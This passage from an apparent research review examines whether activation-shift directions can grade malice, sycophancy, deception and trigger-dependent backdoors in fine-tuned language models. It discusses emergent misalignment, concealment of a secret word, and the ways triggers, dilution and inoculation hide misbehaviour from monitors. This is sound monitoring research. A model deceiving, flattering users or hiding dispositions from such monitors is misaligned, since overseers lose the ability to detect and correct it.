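A removal experiment supports the view that these directions are distinct. Drake and Eberstadt took a model trained on bad medical advice and projected its own misalignment direction out of the activations while it answered. In the layers where this worked best, misaligned answers fell by about half, from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing, and removing the code direction didn't eliminate the behaviour. Removing the model's own direction from every layer brought the rate down to 3.1% but also made the answers less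 coherent.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment directions from different datasets had cosines above 0.8. Whitening probably explains part of the disagreement, since the financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57 before whitening. Differences in the models and their training may explain the rest. The unwhitened value still matters because researchers usually measure activation shift without whitening. The financial direction would then capture 57% of a movement along the sports direction, but much of that overlap comes from high-variance directions that unrelated changes also affect.

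A general direction can still detect malice. The linear monitor that Nghiem and colleagues fitted to the shift along "evil" missed few dangerous checkpoints, although all the test checkpoints came from datasets not used to fit it. Detection only requires some positive overlap with each kind of malice, whereas ranking models also requires those overlaps to be similar. If two models each moved 10 units along their own malicious directions, and those directions had cosines of 0.4 and 0.2 with "evil", their shifts along "evil" would be 4 and 2, and the first model would look twice as malicious only because of the choice of direction.

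A researcher can also search for whatever fine-tuning changed, without choosing a trait in advance. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to break the activations of the original and fine-tuned models into a shared set of features, with an added penalty for failing to reproduce the difference between the two models' activations. The method was applied to ten test models. For emergent misalignment, one of the features with the strongest steering effects responded to sexualised role play, manipulation and risky investments. Another responded to apologies, refusals and talk of ethics. An "evil" direction would probably overlap with the first feature, but a change in when the model refuses could produce only a small shift along that direction.

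Earlier versions of this technique tended to miss such features because the features contribute so little to the activations that the network can reproduce the rest well without them. These features can still have a large effect on behaviour.

### Shifts that depend on the question

Some misbehaviour appears only on one kind of question. Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on answers that were appropriate in one setting, such as advice to researchers to keep and share their data. They then asked the models about settings where the same advice would be harmful, such as what to do with the personal data of an app's users. In Llama-3.2-3B, misaligned answers to these privacy questions rose from 2.4% to 31.2%, but its rate was only 0.8% on the eight questions commonly used to test for emergent misalignment.

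The team repeated the experiment with two other subjects. For one, the training data covered selecting farm animals by sex, and the test questions were about gender equality among people. For the other, the training data described dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and the test questions were about human safety. For each subject, the researchers built a difference-of-means direction from misaligned and aligned answers. Steering the original models along these directions produced more misaligned answers than steering along a random one. But the three directions were nearly at right angles to each other, so measuring a shift along one would give almost no information about shifts along the other two.

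Fine-tuning changes the model's activations before it starts to answer. Bakman and colleagues measured the average movement that fine-tuning caused in the activation at the last token of the training questions. Adding only this movement to the original model's activations as it read the test questions produced far more misaligned answers than adding a random vector. Nghiem and colleagues read their activation shifts at the same position, so this is some evidence that movement there helps to cause misbehaviour. However, the experiment used the whole movement at every layer, and a projection onto one trait direction might contain little of what caused the misaligned answers.

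The activation shift also varied between questions. The original model already represented the training and test questions similarly, and fine-tuning shifted their activations in similar ways. Activations for questions from two unrelated datasets shifted less similarly. Few prompts in a neutral set would resemble the affected questions, so averaging over the set could hide most of the change.

To test whether the similarity between training and test questions was a cause of misalignment, the team reduced it during fine-tuning by subtracting the test questions' average activation from the training questions' activations. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings. But the models also learned the training data less well, which may explain part of the improvement. Their average loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in ordinary fine-tuning.

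These models may not be malicious. They apply a sensible habit in the wrong place, and a small shift along an "evil" direction might describe that correctly. The shift would still be a poor measure of how often they give harmful advice about privacy. Before choosing a direction, a researcher has to decide whether to measure hostility or a tendency to cause harm for any reason.

### Several forms of sycophancy

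A sycophantic model may accept a false claim or adopt the user's opinion. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether two models represent these in the same way. In each conversation, the assistant had already corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. The researchers compared answers that gave in with answers that held firm, using 500 of each for facts and 500 of each for opinions. They built a difference-of-means direction and a probe for each form:

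| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the factual and opinion directions | +0.84 | −0.11 |
| AUROC of the factual probe on factual cases | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AUROC of the factual probe on opinion cases | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| AUROC of the opinion probe on opinion cases | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of the opinion probe on factual cases | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, one direction would be enough to measure both opinion and factual sycophancy. In Llama, a shift of 10 units along the opinion direction would register as −1.1 along the factual direction, so a model that had become much more willing to adopt its users' opinions would look slightly less sycophantic on that measure. Steering Llama with the opinion direction changed its rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while steering with the factual direction changed it by only 19.

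Combining the two directions is a partial solution. If two directions of length one have a cosine of $c$, their average, rescaled to length one, has a cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}$$

with each of them. This gives 0.96 in Gemma and 0.67 in Llama. The combined direction can't distinguish between the forms, though. In Llama, it would give a reading of 6.7 for a model that moved 10 units along the opinion direction, and the same reading for one that moved 5 units along each.

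Some of the difference between the two directions may come from something other than sycophancy. Baez and colleagues matched the conversations for length, number of turns and style of pushback, but they acknowledge that conversations about facts may still differ from those about opinions in other ways.

Sycophancy can also be divided by why a model agrees. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, wrote system prompts for three kinds: going along to keep things friendly, flattering to win approval, and giving in to avoid conflict. They ran Gemma-2 through 948 situations under each prompt and subtracted its activations under a neutral prompt. A probe separated the three kinds perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while a judge that saw only the answers classified 57.8% of them correctly.

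The different system prompts may partly explain that perfect score. When the researchers removed them and relied on the situation to produce each kind of sycophancy, the probe still reached 96.7%, although the situations also differed in wording. All three kinds shared one dominant direction and differed only along weaker ones. In this model, a general sycophancy direction would probably detect all three but not identify which one fine-tuning had instilled.

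### Sycophancy and ordinary agreement

An honest model also agrees with its users when they are right. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about 25 topics, presenting both a position and its opposite as the user's view. Buchan classed the model as sycophantic on a topic if it agreed with both positions more than 60% of the time, as it did on whether cats or dogs are better. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but usually disagreed with the reverse, so it seems to have had a stable preference. Testing only the first claim would have suggested sycophancy.

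Buchan then built a direction by contrasting agreement with disagreement, and steered the model towards disagreement. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, while agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%. Both had started above 90%, so different starting rates don't explain the gap. The model's activations did differ between the two kinds of agreement. On a scale where 1 means two sets of activations vary along identical directions, the two kinds scored 0.15, while random splits of the same data scored 0.32. But the agreement direction projected equally onto both kinds.

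Fine-tuning that makes a model more likely to confirm true statements could therefore produce the same shift along such a direction as fine-tuning that makes it sycophantic. Directions derived from instructions to flatter or not to flatter may avoid some of this problem, but researchers should check, for example by comparing the sycophantic model with one fine-tuned to agree with users only when they are right. If the two models shift by similar amounts, the direction mostly measures agreement.

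Sycophancy can also change with hardly any movement along a sycophancy direction. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models with ready-made directions for roles such as skeptic and judge. These directions all had cosines below 0.17 in absolute value with a sycophancy direction built from sycophantic and honest answers. Yet steering toward three critical roles reduced the models' preference for the answer that matched the user's opinion, measured on a log-probability scale. The average reduction was 68% of that achieved with the sycophancy direction in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. The Gemma result is more convincing because random directions had little effect in Gemma but also reduced sycophancy in Qwen.

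In Gemma, the cosines between the critical role directions and the sycophancy direction were zero or slightly positive. Adding 2,000 units of a role direction therefore moved the activations 0 to 340 units towards sycophancy at that layer, even though the model became less sycophantic. A researcher looking only at the shift would have concluded that the model was unchanged or more sycophantic. A later layer might have given a different reading, and fine-tuning may not use these role directions at all.

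These four studies examined existing models with prompts and steering. None fine-tuned a model to be sycophantic, so they show how a sycophancy shift could mislead but not how often it does. The correlation that Chen and colleagues reported is more direct evidence because it came from fine-tuned models and sycophancy was one of the main traits studied.

Nghiem and colleagues found that they could drop sycophancy from their monitor without losing accuracy. A monitor using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions on the test data as one using all seven traits, while one using honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness and sycophancy didn't match the full monitor. The monitor predicts how often a model gives misaligned answers, so these results don't test how well the sycophancy direction measures sycophancy. A direction could track flattery accurately and still not help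 predict reckless financial advice. The directions also overlap, so the other traits may already supply the information sycophancy would add. The ranking of traits by usefulness varied so much between models (the median rank correlation was 0.04) that a low rank in one model is little evidence of a low rank in another.

### False statements, deception and concealment

"Deception" can refer to making false statements, making statements in order to mislead, or hiding information. A model that has learned a wrong date makes a false statement without trying to mislead anyone, and a model that hides information may say nothing false. A judge that checks answers against the facts can detect false statements, but not whether the model represents them as false.

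In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong trivia answer places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. None of the answers had harmful content, but models trained on the maths answers gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time at the mildest level and more than 60% of the time at the most extreme.

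The team also asked the fine-tuned models 50 neutral questions and measured their shifts along eight persona vectors. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism moved most, and their shifts were larger when the training data was more wrong. The models' answers to new questions in the training domain also became more wrong, so the dishonesty shift rose with the falseness of what the models said. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to grade test models.

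The study doesn't compare the shift with how often the models lied. It also measured the projections on the models' own answers, so they may partly reflect the text of those answers. When the team ran the training data through the original model, before fine-tuning, projections for the same three traits were higher for data that was more wrong. The dishonesty direction seems to respond at least partly to false text, regardless of who wrote it.

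A second experiment separates falsehood from belief more clearly. The researchers took 12 facts that the original model strongly preferred to a false alternative and trained a separate model to assert each false version. They used a truth probe, which scores how true a statement looks from the model's activations, to measure how much of the original belief remained:

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\bar{t}_{\text{true}} - \bar{t}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

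$\bar{t}$ is the mean probe score for true or false versions of the fact, and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. All the models stated the false fact, so a count of false statements couldn't tell them apart. Models with more surviving belief gave more misaligned answers to other questions. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another, with one clear outlier, a fact about Pluto.

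Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then trained a second set of models on the same false facts, using data that described a coherent world in which each fact was true. These models came to represent the false fact as true more often, and for 11 of the 12 facts they were less misaligned. The two kinds of training data had similar projections onto the persona vectors for every trait, including dishonesty and evil, so the projections didn't predict this difference. The team computed them from the original model's activations on the training text. Activation shifts in the fine-tuned models might have separated the two groups, but the team didn't report them for this experiment.

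A researcher studying deception should therefore pair the dishonesty shift with a measure of belief. Two models could give the same wrong date and have equal dishonesty shifts, even though one has a surviving belief of +2 and the other −1. The first model contradicts what it represents as true, while the second is just mistaken.

Belief is hard to measure too. In the experiment with five levels of wrongness, the truth probe became worse at distinguishing the models' trained answers from the truth, but the models still gave higher probabilities to the true answers on multiple-choice questions. A model that states what it represents as false may also have only learned to give wrong answers, without intending to mislead. Evidence of intent would have to come from behaviour, such as lying only when the listener's false belief helps the model reach a goal.

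The honesty direction that predicted dangerous checkpoints well for Nghiem and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because they used it to predict misaligned answers, many of which are bad advice rather than lies. A model can recommend a dangerous investment without concealing anything about it.

Measuring concealment may require a different direction. One of the test models that Kassem and colleagues examined gives hints about a secret word but never says it. It can do this without making a false statement, so its activations might not shift along a direction that separates lies from honest answers. Their method found a feature that affected this model's behaviour when they steered with it, but a feature found in one model that hides one word has not been shown to measure concealment in general.

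### Dispositions that need a trigger

Some test models misbehave only when the prompt contains a particular phrase or resembles their training data. For these models, the average shift over ordinary prompts can be near zero even if the disposition is strong. Suppose 1% of prompts trigger it. The chance that 115 randomly chosen prompts include none of them is $0.99^{115}$, or about 31%. If one prompt triggers it and its activation moves 20 units, that adds only 0.17 units to the average shift.

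Dubiński and colleagues trained models of this kind in 2026. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Dubiński's team found that three common precautions can hide emergent misalignment from general tests, while the models still show it on prompts that resemble the training data. The precautions were diluting the harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation, which adds text to the training prompts to account for the bad behaviour.

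This weakens the inoculation result of Drake and Eberstadt, whose model stopped giving misaligned answers and barely moved along the misalignment direction when its training data described the insecure code as a security exercise. None of their eight test questions mentioned code. A model that misbehaved only in coding tasks would have passed, and its activations would have shifted little on fixed prompts without the trigger. The two measures could therefore agree even if the model still misbehaved in coding tasks.

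Dilution complicates calibration because the obvious way to produce models with different strengths of a trait is to vary the share of harmful answers in the training data. A model trained on 10% harmful answers may have a weak general disposition, or a strong one that appears only on prompts like the harmful examples. The shift and the expression rate could be low in both cases. Adding test questions that resemble the training data, and reporting their results separately, would help distinguish the two cases.

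If the researcher knows the trigger, the solution is to measure the shift on matched prompts with and without it:

$$\text{triggered shift} = \text{shift}_{\text{with}} - \text{shift}_{\text{without}}$$

Each term already compares the fine-tuned model with the original on the same prompts, so the subtraction leaves out the effect that the trigger's words have on any model. People who build a test model usually know its trigger, but those who audit somebody else's model usually don't and can only try many kinds of prompt and look for individual ones with unusually large shifts. Nghiem and colleagues say their evaluation offers no guarantees for deliberately hidden backdoors or for models that behave differently when they detect a test.

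### How the three dispositions compare

The evidence on fine-tuned models is strongest for malice:

| Disposition | What a single direction captures | What it can miss | Evidence for grading fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | Misalignment from the data it came from, and often enough from other harmful advice to detect it | Malice from unrelated datasets, and harmful habits limited to one topic | Moderate: several experiments compare shifts with behaviour, mostly after training on code or harmful advice |
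| Sycophancy | Factual and opinion sycophancy together in Gemma-3-12B, but mainly one of them in Llama-3.1-8B | The other form, and the difference between flattery and justified agreement | Limited: Chen and colleagues report a correlation, but the studies of separate forms used prompts and steering |
| Deception | An increase in false statements | Whether the model represents the statement as false, intent to mislead, and concealment | Weak: Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that the dishonesty shift grows with the wrongness of the training data, but did not compare it with a rate of lying |
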